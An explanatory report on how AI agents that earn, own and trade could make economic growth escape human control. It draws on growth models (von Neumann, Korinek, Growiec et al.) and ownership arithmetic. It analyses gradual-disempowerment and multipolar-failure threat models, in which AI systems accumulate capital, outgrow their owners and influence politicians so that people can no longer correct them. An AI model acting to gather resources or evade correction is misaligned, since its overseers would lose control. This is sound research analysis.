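# Could AI agents that own property and trade with one another take economic growth out of human control?

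## The scenario and what "losing control" would mean

Today's economy needs people to do the work, put up the money and buy what is produced. Some economists and AI researchers have described a future economy that doesn't need people for any of these. AI agents would earn, own, invest and trade, and output would grow through their dealings with one another, without people taking part. The writers who take this scenario seriously disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe or merely a strange kind of prosperity, and at least one of them doubts that it will happen.

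The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described an early version of the idea in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers have families to feed, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a business-running program. Each step raises profits, so a board that looked only at profit would take all of them. Next, an algorithm-run investment fund takes over the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between companies instead of into the mother's car. Sales can keep growing throughout. In the last step, the whole economy consists of algorithm-run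 banks lending to algorithm-run companies, which supply other algorithm-run companies, and together they open mines, lay railways and build factories for nobody in particular.

An earlier version of the story went further. In *Book Review* (2016), Alexander's discussion of a book by the economist Robin Hanson about emulated human minds, the last step left no humans alive because keeping them was inefficient. Alexander dropped that detail when he rewrote the story, which doesn't need it, because people could lose control of the economy without anyone dying.

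"I don't think the future will be like this," Alexander wrote near the end. He expected superintelligent AI to emerge suddenly from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. He used the battery company to illustrate what he thought would follow if AI reached human ability without a sudden explosion of intelligence soon after, and the economy grew fast.

### The terms

Economic growth is a rise in what an economy produces. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the finished goods and services that a country turns out in a year. Statisticians add it up by type of buyer:

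GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

Here C is household consumption, I is investment (the machines, buildings and software that firms buy to produce other things), G is government purchases, and X − M is exports less imports. A dollar of investment counts as much as a dollar of consumption. Steel that goes into a robot does not count separately, because the robot's price already includes it.

This makes an economy without consumers possible in theory. Alexander imagines a steel company that buys only mining robots and a robot company that buys only steel, each from the other. The steel counts as an input and the robots count as investment, so GDP can rise every year even though consumption (C) is zero.

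Real economies are a long way from that. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over society step by step without AI suddenly seizing power. In *Book Review*, Alexander claimed that most consumers are already companies, governments and organisations. That may be true if one counts every sale, since a part can be sold several times before it reaches a household, but it is not true of American GDP. Households' share could fall, though. Suppose households consume 70 units out of 100 and the other 30 are invested. If consumption stays flat while investment grows by 10% a year, GDP almost quadruples in 25 years and households' share falls to about 18%.

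Capital means the machines, buildings, computers and robots that firms use to produce other things. The capital share is the part of total income that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of American GDP has been around 60% for more than a century, which leaves roughly 40% for capital. If machines did all the work, wages would disappear and the capital share would approach 100%. People's income would then depend on what they owned, or on what the state or somebody else gave them.

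In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks, including purchases and sales, without approval of each step. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two such assistants whose users want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. After negotiating, one gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend on a later request that matters more to its user. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* uses a looser definition, which requires only that a system act autonomously, sense its surroundings, act on them and have a goal. Its examples include a social network's news feed, which has influence but does not buy anything.

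An agent that handles money does not necessarily own it. To own it, the agent would have to be a legal person, which is a human being or a body, such as a company, that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, gives the example of Toyota, which owns land and money despite having neither body nor mind. Legal title is ownership that a court will recognise and enforce. Practical control is the ability to decide how an asset is used, with or without title. People often control assets they do not own, as when a trustee runs a fortune that belongs to a child. Similarly, a program that alone holds the password to a cryptocurrency account has practical control of the coins, whoever has title to them. When Kulveit and colleagues, citing Alexander, write that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves", "effectively" must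 refer to practical control, since a system can run its own affairs long before any court recognises it as an owner.

### Three losses

"Losing control" can mean three things. People can lose their share of the economy, owning a shrinking fraction of it as it grows. They can lose the power to decide what it produces, buys and invests in, even where they are the owners. And they can lose the ability to change its course once they dislike it. Writers switch between these meanings, but each loss can happen without the others.

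Alexander's imagined self-running charity can illustrate share. A rich donor sets it up with one fixed preference, to support mathematical research. Suppose such charities hold 1% of all capital, put everything they earn into non-voting shares, and grow by 10% a year, while people spend most of their income and their capital grows by 3%. After about seventy years, the charities own half of all capital. By then, people are almost eight times as rich as they were at the start. They still run every company, and their parliament can still tax the charities or dissolve them.

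People can stop making economic decisions while still owning the capital. Alexander also describes an automated investment fund: savers send it money and a couple of years later get back what they hope is more, with no human involved in between. If everybody saved this way, and the companies in the portfolio were also run by algorithms, people would own all of the capital but make almost none of the decisions. They could still withdraw their money, and a legislature could still order the funds to stop.

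Alexander's example for correction is an automated Uber. Somebody writes a ride-hailing program that deals in bitcoin, takes a small cut of each fare, and uses it to pay whoever supplies the processing power to keep it running. Drivers own their cars, passengers choose their journeys, and the program itself takes in little money. But a government that wanted to ban it would have no company to close, and Alexander concludes that it would have to arrest every driver and passenger. He probably overestimates how hard the program would be to stop, since it needs phones, app stores and payment networks that a state can put pressure on. On his assumptions, though, people would own and use the system every day without being able to switch it off.

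Each of the three losses is distinct from poverty. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but their economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In *Book Review*, Alexander pictured something like the relative kind, in which people in enclaves live comfortably off their investments while the machine economy "buzzes around them". He thought this slightly worse than a future with friendly AI and much better than anyone had a right to expect. Readers who care mainly about living standards may agree with him, but those who care about self-government probably won't.

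### How the idea developed

Alexander had trouble explaining how the economy could stop involving people. He reasoned that, historically, the first companies sell to humans and later ones sell to those companies, so every company serves human demand, directly or indirectly. A human must also fund the first company, so humans should remain "the stockholders of last resort", though he added "(is this right?)". The remaining explanation was accident. If a hundred layers separated a mine from a consumer, and each layer deviated slightly from what the one before it wanted, the hundredth could be far off. He pointed to two pricing algorithms that had pushed a book on fly genetics above $20 million, and to plans for floating platforms midway between New York and London that would let traders exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic.

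Two years later, the economist Anton Korinek described a scenario that needs no accident. Textbook economics assigns consumption to humans and investment to machines. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, instead treated both as entities that absorb resources to maintain or multiply themselves, and concluded that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible. His slides give mundane reasons why machines might come to command more resources under existing property rules: somebody gives them resources, they are more productive, or they are more patient and so save more. They could also gain resources outside those rules, through superior cunning or plain force, and none of this requires them to be conscious.

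*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single human or machine causes it. In some of them, competition drives automated companies to trade with one another until their network needs nothing from outside. Commenters on the post raised an objection that applies to the whole literature: a fully automated company that serves its shareholders faithfully can join the same network and produce just as efficiently, so it is unclear how the shareholders would lose. Critch argued that companies with no aim except to acquire more tend to beat those that spend on anything else. The disagreement matters because if faithful companies can keep up, people would lose decisions to automation but perhaps nothing more.

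By 2025, two research papers had approached the subject differently. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies have served people largely because they needed people's labour, and that this reason weakens as they need less of it. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect agents to trade too fast for people to oversee directly, but they treat this as a design problem. They ask whether such an economy emerges by accident or by intention, and how "permeable" it is, meaning how easily events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa. On the present course, they expect an accidental and highly permeable economy. They want one that people can steer. In the terms above, they accept a large loss of decisions and try to prevent a loss of correction.

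The historian Yuval Noah Harari has brought a similar picture to a far larger public. His *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), in a passage that Publishers Weekly quoted, describes a mining corporation and a robotics corporation that live by selling to each other, which is Alexander's loop with iron in place of steel. Harari's own contribution is about law and politics. In 2017 he suggested that algorithms might become owners through the same legal device that lets companies own things. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a legal framework for companies run by AI agents. Harari (2026), in *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, replied that such companies could own property, hire, sue and even fund political campaigns with no human involved. In an interview reported in Ámbito's *Yuval Harari volvió a criticar la propuesta de Javier Milei*, he warned that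 the richest corporation in a country might give money to politicians in return for more rights for AIs. The loss of humans' share of the economy could in this way lead to the loss of their ability to correct it, a possibility Alexander had only touched on when he mentioned companies that take over their regulators.

*Legal personhood for AI companies* (Milei, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. A creditor can seize the assets of a company with legal personality, and a court can dissolve it. On this view, legal title to property makes an AI company easier to correct, and the danger is an agent with practical control but no legal existence, like the automated Uber. The argument is good for companies that stay within a court's reach, but weaker for a company rich enough to change the law before a court acts.

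The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) objects that all this has already happened, because corporations have behaved as non-human intelligences since the Dutch East India Company, pursuing profit whatever the harm. In an interview reported by Ámbito, Harari answers that humans still take every corporate decision in the end, and that a human chief executive also cares about children and a private life. The yacht and the retirement savings in the battery story are examples of such private motives. It is hard to say how much these motives restrain companies, and neither side offers a measurement.

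### What would have to be true

For the full scenario, in which people lose share, decisions and correction together, four things have to hold:

1. Machines can do every essential task, meaning every task without which output cannot be produced, however much of everything else there is.
2. AI agents keep what they earn, by legal title or by practical control.
3. Their holdings grow faster than people's.
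4. Owners and governments cannot intervene, or do not.

If the first condition fails, people still earn wages and can threaten to stop working. If the second fails, the money flows back to whoever owns the agents, and the result may be a very unequal human economy, which is a different problem from losing control. The third determines whether agents that own things remain a curiosity, like one charity for mathematics, or come to hold most of the capital. The fourth requires evidence about people's power if the claim is that they "cannot" act, and about whether voters and shareholders would mind enough to act if the claim is that they "do not".

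Smaller versions of the scenario need fewer of these conditions. Loss of decisions requires only part of the first and neither the second nor the third, because owners can hand over their choices while people still do much of the work. Someone who finds the idea of a program owning a bank absurd may still have reason to worry about whether people or programs choose the bank's loans.

The full version requires four conditions, so it should be less likely than any one of them. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen. But they are not independent, because meeting some conditions could make others more likely. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that gain from automation to spend part of the gain on shaping policy and public opinion, and it would be harder to pass a law against agents that already held a large fraction of the economy's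 capital.

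## Growth theory: can an economy grow with machines as its customers?

Growth theory tries to explain why economic output rises over decades. In most of its models, the reason for producing anything is that households want to consume. But growth may be mathematically possible without households, and Alexander's steel and mining-robot companies are a simple way to check. He gave no figures, so the ones below are illustrative.

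Suppose a robot mines 12 tonnes of steel a year, a new robot takes 40 tonnes to build, and a tenth of all robots wear out each year. A hundred robots then mine 1,200 tonnes, enough for 30 new ones. Ten old robots wear out, so the year ends with 120. The growth rate is

12/40 − 1/10 = 20% a year

and the stock of robots doubles in a little under four years.

If people take a quarter of the steel for bridges and saucepans, 9 tonnes per robot are left, and growth falls to 9/40 − 1/10 = 12.5% a year. After 25 years, a loop that started with 100 robots has about 9,500 if people take nothing and about 1,900 if they take a quarter. That quarter grows from 300 tonnes a year at the start to about 5,700. People could take up to two thirds of the steel without reducing the number of robots.

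Human customers therefore slow this economy's growth, but the robots' productivity matters far more. If each robot mined only 4 tonnes a year, the steel would only replace the robots that wear out. At 3 tonnes, the number of robots would shrink by 2.5% a year even if humans took nothing.

### Von Neumann's model

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the general case in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), which he first presented at Princeton in 1932. His economy has any number of goods and any number of processes, each of which uses up some goods and produces others a year later. Production can be circular, with steel used to make robots and robots used to make steel. He looked for a state in which everything grows at the same rate, which requires two sets of conditions.

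For every good, the economy cannot use more than it makes. If α is the growth factor (1.2 for growth of 20%), then

α × (amount of the good used up) ≤ (amount of the good produced)

and a good in surplus has a price of zero. For every process, competition removes any profit beyond the interest on the money tied up in it. If β is the interest factor, then

β × (value of what the process uses up) ≥ (value of what it produces)

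and a process that makes a loss shuts down. Von Neumann proved that prices and production levels satisfying all of this always exist, that α equals β, and that technology alone fixes their value. In the steel loop, somebody who lends out one robot can get 1.2 robots back after a year, so the interest rate is 20%, the same as the growth rate.

The growth rate falls below the rate of return once owners spend some of their profit. HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* describes a 1960 extension of this kind by the economist Michio Morishima. In the loop, each robot mines 12 tonnes, and 4 of those replace wear, leaving a profit of 8 tonnes. If people take 3 tonnes of the profit, the return on a robot is still 20%, but only five eighths of the profit goes back into robots, so growth is again 12.5%.

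Von Neumann's original model has workers, but they are not customers in the usual sense. He treated their food as an input, like coal, and assumed that all income above the necessities of life is reinvested. *Introducing Formalism in Economics*, a history of the model, compares his workers to draft animals. Replacing a worker's bread with a robot's electricity would change the numbers in the model but not the theorem. In that sense, economists have had a theory of growth without consumers since the 1930s, although von Neumann was studying the mathematics of equilibrium, not making a forecast.

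The theorem doesn't guarantee growth. Von Neumann noted that α can be below one, because the available processes "may really be unproductive", and then the economy shrinks. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) tests for growth by finding the highest ratio of output to input that every good can reach and checking whether it is above one. For an economy without people, that is an engineering problem. Some set of machines would have to make all of its own parts, including the chips, the lubricants and the machines that make the chips, with enough left over to expand. In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander admitted that he couldn't judge whether a whole economy's worth of products could form such a loop. Von Neumann's proof doesn't settle the question, because it takes the processes and their productivity as given.

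### Korinek's humans and machines

Von Neumann also assumed that natural resources, and labour with them, can expand without limit. Korinek's framework drops this assumption. In the slides of January 2018, Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, put his equal treatment of humans and machines into equations. Both supply work as well as absorbing goods, and output is

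Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T)

where L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, A_h and A_m are their productivities, and T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Humans and machines divide the whole of Y between them. A group whose members absorb more than they need to maintain themselves grows, and one whose members absorb less shrinks. This is the population theory of Thomas Malthus (1798), extended to machines.

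Korinek then drew a frontier, which shows every combination of human and machine populations that the economy can sustain permanently. He illustrated it with a simple production function:

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

Here α measures how much the fixed resource matters and is unrelated to von Neumann's growth factor. The results below show the frontier when α is one half and T is 1, assuming that a human and a machine do the same amount of work and that a human needs 0.1 units of output a year to survive and a machine needs 0.02.

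| Economy | Humans | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| As many people as possible | 156 | 469 | 25 |
| Machines only | 0 | 2,500 | 50 |

In this example, machines raise the number of people the land can support from 100 to 156, but only because each machine needs less than half a human's upkeep. A machine that needed more than that would use up more of the scarce output than it added for people. But the economy with no people has the largest output of the three, so anyone who judged them by GDP would choose it.

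In the middle row, a human competes with a machine that works for 0.02, so the human's wage is also 0.02, a fifth of what the human needs to live. The rest has to come from owning the fixed resource and collecting rent on it. Korinek made the same point in his slides that September, where he named the scarcity of irreproducible resources as the mechanism that endangers humanity.

If machine productivity keeps rising, Korinek showed, human numbers and human wages fall towards zero unless one of three things is true:

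- people own everything, and machines absorb only what they need to keep running;
- machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into human goods;
- machines need something that only human labour can produce.

Only the last of these would keep people in the economy as workers. The human half of the model is somewhat doubtful, because Malthus expected population to rise with income, but in rich countries birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen. The frontier is better evidence of how many people a given stock of resources could support than of how many there would be.

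Korinek added that measured growth depends on whose purchases are counted, because humans and machines buy different things and the goods machines buy get cheaper faster. If the output of chips and electricity doubles while that of food and housing stays the same, the economy has doubled measured by what machines buy but has not grown measured by what people buy. GDP weights the two by spending, so as machines' share of spending rises, the official growth rate moves closer to the growth rate of what machines buy.

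### Bottlenecks

In Korinek's example, a machine can replace a human one for one. Whether AI can do that in every task that matters is the main uncertainty in the whole theory. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, organise their analysis around it. They combine physical capital K with a cognitive input S, meaning all the thinking and directing that production requires:

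Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ), with θ below zero

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

H is human cognitive work and AI is the work done by AI software. α and β are weights. The exponents measure how well one input can replace another. A negative exponent means each input needs the other, as a van needs a driver. If ω lies between 0 and 1, AI can do all the cognitive work alone.

Take equal weights and set ω to −1. The second formula then simplifies to

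S = 2 × H × AI / (H + AI)

If human work and AI are both at 1, cognitive input is 1. With human work unchanged, cognitive input rises to 1.5 when AI is at 3, 1.8 when AI is at 9, and 1.98 when AI is at 99. Even unlimited AI can at most double cognitive input, because human work remains essential and its amount is fixed. Output rises by even less at first. If K and S combine in the same way, doubling S without adding capital raises output by a third.

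A robot economy can hit the same limit. Suppose every new mining robot needs a bearing that only people know how to make, and people can make 60 bearings a year. The robot company can then build at most 60 robots a year, however much steel it has. The stock levels off at 600 robots, when the 60 built each year only replace the 60 that wear out.

The economy could grow far beyond its present size even if some human task remains essential. With an exponent ω of −1, cognitive input can at most double, but with an exponent of −0.1 it can reach 1,024 times its starting level. Growiec and colleagues cite research finding that human cognitive work and software have complemented each other over recent decades, which suggests that ω has been negative. It may be different for systems that can also do the human part.

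They describe five futures, and the differences in who receives the income are as large as the differences in growth.

| Case | What limits growth | Who receives the income in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Human cognitive work | Workers and owners of capital |
| Some essential tasks automated | Human work in the remaining tasks | Workers and owners of capital, after a period of high AI income |
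| All essential tasks automated | Computers, robots and other capital | Owners of capital |
| Dual economy of humans and AI | Capital, of which AI owns more and more | Increasingly AI |
| AI economy | Resources available to AI | AI, with people receiving whatever it allows |

When AI has automated only some of the essential tasks, workers move into the others, where they are scarce and well paid. Those remaining tasks take up a growing share of spending because their productivity rises more slowly, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. In the long run, AI software's share of income falls to zero. People can remain the main customers in such an economy, even if it has many AI agents, because people have most of the money.

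Once AI can do every essential task, capital limits output and human work no longer does. With equal weights, θ at −1, and more cognitive input than the machines can use, the production function reduces to Y = 2K. Output is then a fixed multiple of capital, just as steel is a fixed multiple of robots, so the economy reduces to the steel loop. Here too, the software earns almost nothing because it can be copied until it fills all the available hardware, and the income goes to the hardware's owners.

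In that case, Growiec and colleagues still assume that people own the capital. In their dual economy, by contrast, AI systems keep what they earn and build up capital alongside people's, and the economy needs people less and less. They point out that it makes no difference to human incomes whether the profits go to autonomous AI or to foreigners. They expect the human part of the economy to shrink towards zero as a share of the total. But they deliberately leave preferences and market design unspecified, so they can't derive this from savings rates, and the outcome could change if people saved more or AI agents saved less.

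Their framework also doesn't explain how AI gets from one case to the next. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) try to explain this in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, doing a task generates data, and the data make machines better at that task. When the economy badly needs a task that machines can't yet do profitably, people must keep doing a lot of it. Their work can therefore remove the bottleneck, by generating the data that eventually let machines replace them.

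The outcome depends on σ, which measures how easily one task's output can replace another's, and η, which governs how much extra data add to a machine's productivity. If σ is no more than 1/η, machines end up doing almost everything. Otherwise, the economy can get stuck with capital concentrated in a few data-rich tasks, while people do the rest and wages rise without limit. If data from one task also help with related tasks, and chains of such links connect the whole economy, full automation occurs whatever the values of σ and η.

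Without new capital, the share of tasks that people do falls slowly, following a power law. For example, it might halve each time the elapsed time doubles, from 40% in year 10 to 20% in year 20, 10% in year 40 and 5% in year 80. When Farboodi and colleagues let capital accumulate in their model, output reaches infinity in a finite time while wages stagnate.

Together, the models suggest that essential human tasks are a weaker barrier than they first appear, if practice always makes machines better at them. But some tasks may stay human however much machines practice. For example, if the law requires a human judge, training machines on more courtroom data won't change the law.

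### Who will buy the goods?

Many people first object that companies that replace their workers also lose their customers. This dispute is more than a century old. The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky claimed that capitalist production creates its own market, and that a planned economy with full information and freedom to move labour and capital could avoid gluts however little people consumed. In his view, a glut of steel meant only that production was out of proportion, with too few buyers of steel in other industries. Rosa Luxemburg quoted the claim in 1913 to attack it.

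It came back in February 2026 with CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, which describes itself as "a scenario, not a prediction". It is written as a memo from June 2028, with American unemployment at 10.2% and the stock market down 38% from its peak. In this scenario, AI agents have taken over white-collar work, profits have soared, and laid-off workers have cut their spending. Companies that sell to those workers then try to protect their margins by buying more AI and laying off more people, in a loop "with no natural brake". The memo calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates, because machines spend nothing on discretionary goods.

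One of its examples shows why falling demand would not stop the spiral. A company that spends $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI switches to spending $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget quadruples, but its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million, so it has reason to make the switch even when sales are poor. Fortune (2026) judged the thesis plausible, depending on how much of the effort and delay in everyday transactions AI can remove.

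*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) formally defines Ghost GDP as the gap between the growth of output and the growth of labour income. If output grows by 5% and wages fall by 2%, the gap is seven percentage points. The danger is that owners of capital spend less of each extra dollar than workers do. If workers spend 90 cents and owners spend 40, moving $100 from wages to profits cuts consumption by $50. Whether this causes a slump depends on what the owners do with the $50. If they buy robots with it, total spending doesn't change. Ghost GDP would be just as large in that case, so it is a poor warning sign by itself.

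The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) made the best-known part of this reply two days after the memo appeared. GDP is by definition a sum of spending, so when measured output booms, some kind of spending must rise too, and total demand cannot collapse. Citadel Securities argued that a lasting slump would require faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no response from governments, almost no opportunities for investment and no limit on computing power. The limit on computing power matters because computing gets more expensive as companies demand more of it, and a company will keep its employees if they cost less than the computers.

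The accounting identity is correct, but it proves less than Citadel Securities wanted. National accounts record unsold goods as investment in inventories, so the identity holds even in the worst slumps. It therefore cannot rule out a boom that ends with companies cutting production, which is roughly what CitriniResearch describes. And if consumption falls while output keeps growing, the identity implies that other spending, probably investment, is replacing it. Citadel Securities meant this as reassurance, but for workers, growth with falling consumption would describe the machine economy.

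Korinek had drawn that conclusion in 2018, when he called it a "fallacy" that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods". Machines need chips, electricity and spare parts, and orders for these are demand like any other. CitriniResearch's own story includes plenty of this demand. Its consumer economy shrinks, but companies reinvest record profits in computing, and the largest data-centre companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on construction and equipment.

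Korinek's answer refutes the claim that growth without human buyers is impossible, but it doesn't show whether the transition would be smooth. A restaurant can't become a chip factory when its customers lose their jobs, and a laid-off manager still owes the same mortgage. Von Neumann's model doesn't address these problems because he left out what he called "monetary complications". These include the kind of slump CitriniResearch fears, in which borrowers default, lenders hoard cash, and savings stop turning into investment. His model also starts with the economy already growing in the right proportions, which Tugan-Baranovsky had to assume a planner could arrange.

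Alexander had a different worry about buyers. He accepted that a rich person might pay to set up a steel loop, but asked why anyone would want to. One reason is the growth rate. The owner of 100 robots can take 800 tonnes of steel a year for ever. If the owner instead left the loop alone for ten years, they would have 619 robots and could take about 4,950 tonnes a year from then on. Somebody who wants steel only for human uses may therefore let the loop keep trading steel for robots for a long time before taking any out.

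The turnpike theorems, which *Von Neumann's growth model* summarises, generalise this result. They show that the best path for an economy with a distant goal runs almost entirely along the path of fastest growth. This makes it hard to tell a machine economy that serves people from one that doesn't, because for most of their history both would have low consumption, high investment and machines trading with machines. They differ in whether people can take the steel when they want it, which depends on ownership and control.

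The first commenter under *Ascended Economy?* was sure that the consumer would survive. He argued that billions of people have a great deal of economic inertia, and that even if AI made nearly all of them obsolete, a few million enormously rich owners of the first AIs would remain and would certainly buy things. But to remain the economy's main customers, those owners would have to increase their spending as fast as output grew. Citadel Securities gives some reason to think they could. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted that productivity would bring a fifteen-hour working week, but people chose to consume far more instead. That happened at growth rates of around 2%, which double output every 35 years. At the steel loop's 20%, the owners would have to double their consumption every four years, and even luxuries like the glacier water from Pluto that Alexander imagined the super-rich drinking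 might not be enough.

### What the models assume

In these models, an economy can grow without human buyers as long as machines produce more than they use up and somebody puts the surplus back into machines. One reason to reinvest is that people eventually want something the machines will make, but von Neumann simply assumed the reinvestment, and the mathematics works just as well.

None of the models proves that machines can meet the first requirement without people. Growiec and colleagues assume full automation by setting the value of ω, and Farboodi and colleagues derive it from the assumption that data keep making machines more productive. Even if machines meet the requirement, they may not do so for long, because a planet has limited ore, land and energy. If the steel loop has to mine poorer ore each year, growth stops when a robot's yearly output falls from 12 tonnes to 4. In the numerical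 version of Korinek's economy, the machines stop multiplying at 2,500 unless their productivity improves, and doubling their productivity gives only a one-time doubling of output. A prediction of infinite output in finite time is therefore best read as a sign that growth could be very fast until something the model leaves out becomes scarce.

The weakest part of these models is their account of who reinvests the surplus. Von Neumann's model has no owners who might prefer to spend it. Growiec and colleagues expect households to save enough. Korinek describes machines as if they maximised their own growth, which he considers mathematically equivalent to giving them preferences, but he offers no evidence that AI systems would behave that way. A trading agent that works for a pensioner would presumably send her the profits every month, and she would spend them on herself rather than on more robots.

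## Ownership theory: would AI agents come to hold most capital?

As long as every agent sends its profits to some person, people own the machine economy however large it gets. This is the idea behind Alexander's "stockholders of last resort". Anyone who traces a share back through funds and holding companies should eventually reach a person.

Circular ownership looks like an exception but isn't one. Suppose two companies each own 90% of the other, and people own the remaining 10% of both. If x is people's ultimate stake in each company, then

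x = 0.1 + 0.9x

and x is 1. People own everything, because a tenth of the money leaves the circle for them each time it goes round. Now suppose that a charity with no owner holds one of those ten percentage points. People's stake falls to 90%, and the charity ends up with 10% of both companies although it directly holds only 1% of the shares. The argument fails when some owner has no owner of its own.

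Alexander allowed for this in *Ascended Economy?* by imagining a charity for mathematical research that might account for 0.1% of the preferences guiding the economy. He reasoned that the charity would be only as powerful as its share of the money, which is true at any given moment, but that share can grow.

### How agents could get started

An agent could get its first capital from a donor, as in Alexander's example, or steal it. An investment fund could outlive everybody with a claim on it. Agents could also keep what they earn. Growiec and colleagues think companies might allow this because it helps the companies win market share. The agents might then hold the money as legal persons, through human front men, or illegally.

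This is how their dual economy begins. Even if AI systems respect human property, Growiec and colleagues expect the AI ownership share, the fraction of all capital that AI agents hold on their own account, to approach one, because human work becomes negligible compared with AI work.

This argument is missing a step. People can own robots too, so their capital need not become negligible even if their work does. Since income in this framework goes to the owners of hardware, an AI system that owned only itself would earn almost nothing. Korinek described machines in this position as "emancipated but broke", because their work would pay only for their upkeep.

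Agents would therefore have to acquire hardware early, while good software is still scarce and well paid. They might also earn what Korinek calls agency rents, the extra income an employee can keep because the employer can't check everything the employee does. After that, their share depends on how much they save and the return on their savings, which Growiec and colleagues leave open.

### The arithmetic of a growing share

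Suppose AI agents earn a return r_A on their wealth each year and spend a fraction c_A of it on anything other than more capital. Their wealth then grows at r_A − c_A. People's wealth grows at r_H − c_H, leaving out wages and transfers for now. The ratio of AI wealth to human wealth grows at the difference between the two:

(r_A − r_H) + (c_H − c_A)

The ratio of agents' capital to people's capital grows at a rate equal to the agents' return minus people's return, plus people's spending rate minus the agents' spending rate. If agents start with 1% of all capital, they have 1/99 as much as people, so the ratio must grow 99-fold before they have half. With continuous compounding, the time this takes is ln 99, or about 4.6, divided by the ratio's growth rate.

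| AI ownership share at the start | Years to reach half, gap of 4 points | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 173 | 69 | 23 |
| 1% | 115 | 46 | 15 |
| 10% | 55 | 22 | 7 |

The size of the gap matters much more than the starting share. Starting with a tenth as much capital delays agents by 58 years if the gap is 4 points, but by only 8 years if it is 30. With no gap, their share never changes, however fast the economy grows or however clever the agents are. So anyone arguing that agents would come to hold most capital must give a reason why they would earn more than people or spend less.

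In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel apply much the same arithmetic to rich and poor people. They argue that capital accumulation has so far corrected itself. When the rich accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise, because somebody with two hands has little use for a third hammer. After full automation, robots would stay useful as they multiply, so this correction would disappear.

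If everybody then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, inequality would stop growing. Trammell and Patel guess it would settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person gets all the income. The highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But they expect the rich to save more and earn higher returns, so that almost everything eventually belongs to whoever starts out rich and stays patient.

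In their essay, the winners are families, trusts and foundations. One reader replied that the essay should have named AIs instead, and that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero. The equation applies equally to a patient heir and a patient AI agent, so the disagreement is about which will have the advantage. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complained that the essay makes so many claims that he kept losing track of them. The two that matter here are that some owners will earn higher returns than others and that some will save more.

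### Can people earn the same returns?

People can presumably hire the same agents to manage their money. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* reports an argument that if everyone had roughly equally good AI advisers, all fortunes would grow at the same rate and today's inequality would last forever. By the same argument, an agent with 1% of all capital would stay at 1%.

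Trammell and Patel accept that equal budgets would buy equally good advice, but they expect large fortunes to earn more than small ones, as larger American university endowments did between 1980 and 2010. Much of the fastest growth happens in young private companies, which ordinary savers can't buy into, and private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. At first this would hurt the agents, since a newly independent agent with a small account would have worse access to private companies than a big pension fund. It would help agents only if they came to be among the largest investors.

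The advantage of size also means that some people would do much worse than humans as a group. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans own no stocks at all, and that the poorer half of the country has about half its wealth in real estate, mostly ordinary houses that aren't used to make chips or robots. Capital owned by humans could keep pace overall with capital owned by AIs while most people fell far behind.

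In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren argues that even rich humans would miss much of the growth. The landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, but within one or two centuries it had at best a minor role. Landlords could charge farmers almost all of the surplus as rent because they knew what a field would yield, but they didn't know what a factory on the same site would earn, so industrialists kept much of the profit. Beren expects human investors to have the same trouble predicting the earnings of AI-run companies in industries that don't exist yet. Diversifying wouldn't help much, because no index fund holds the new companies where most of the growth happens.

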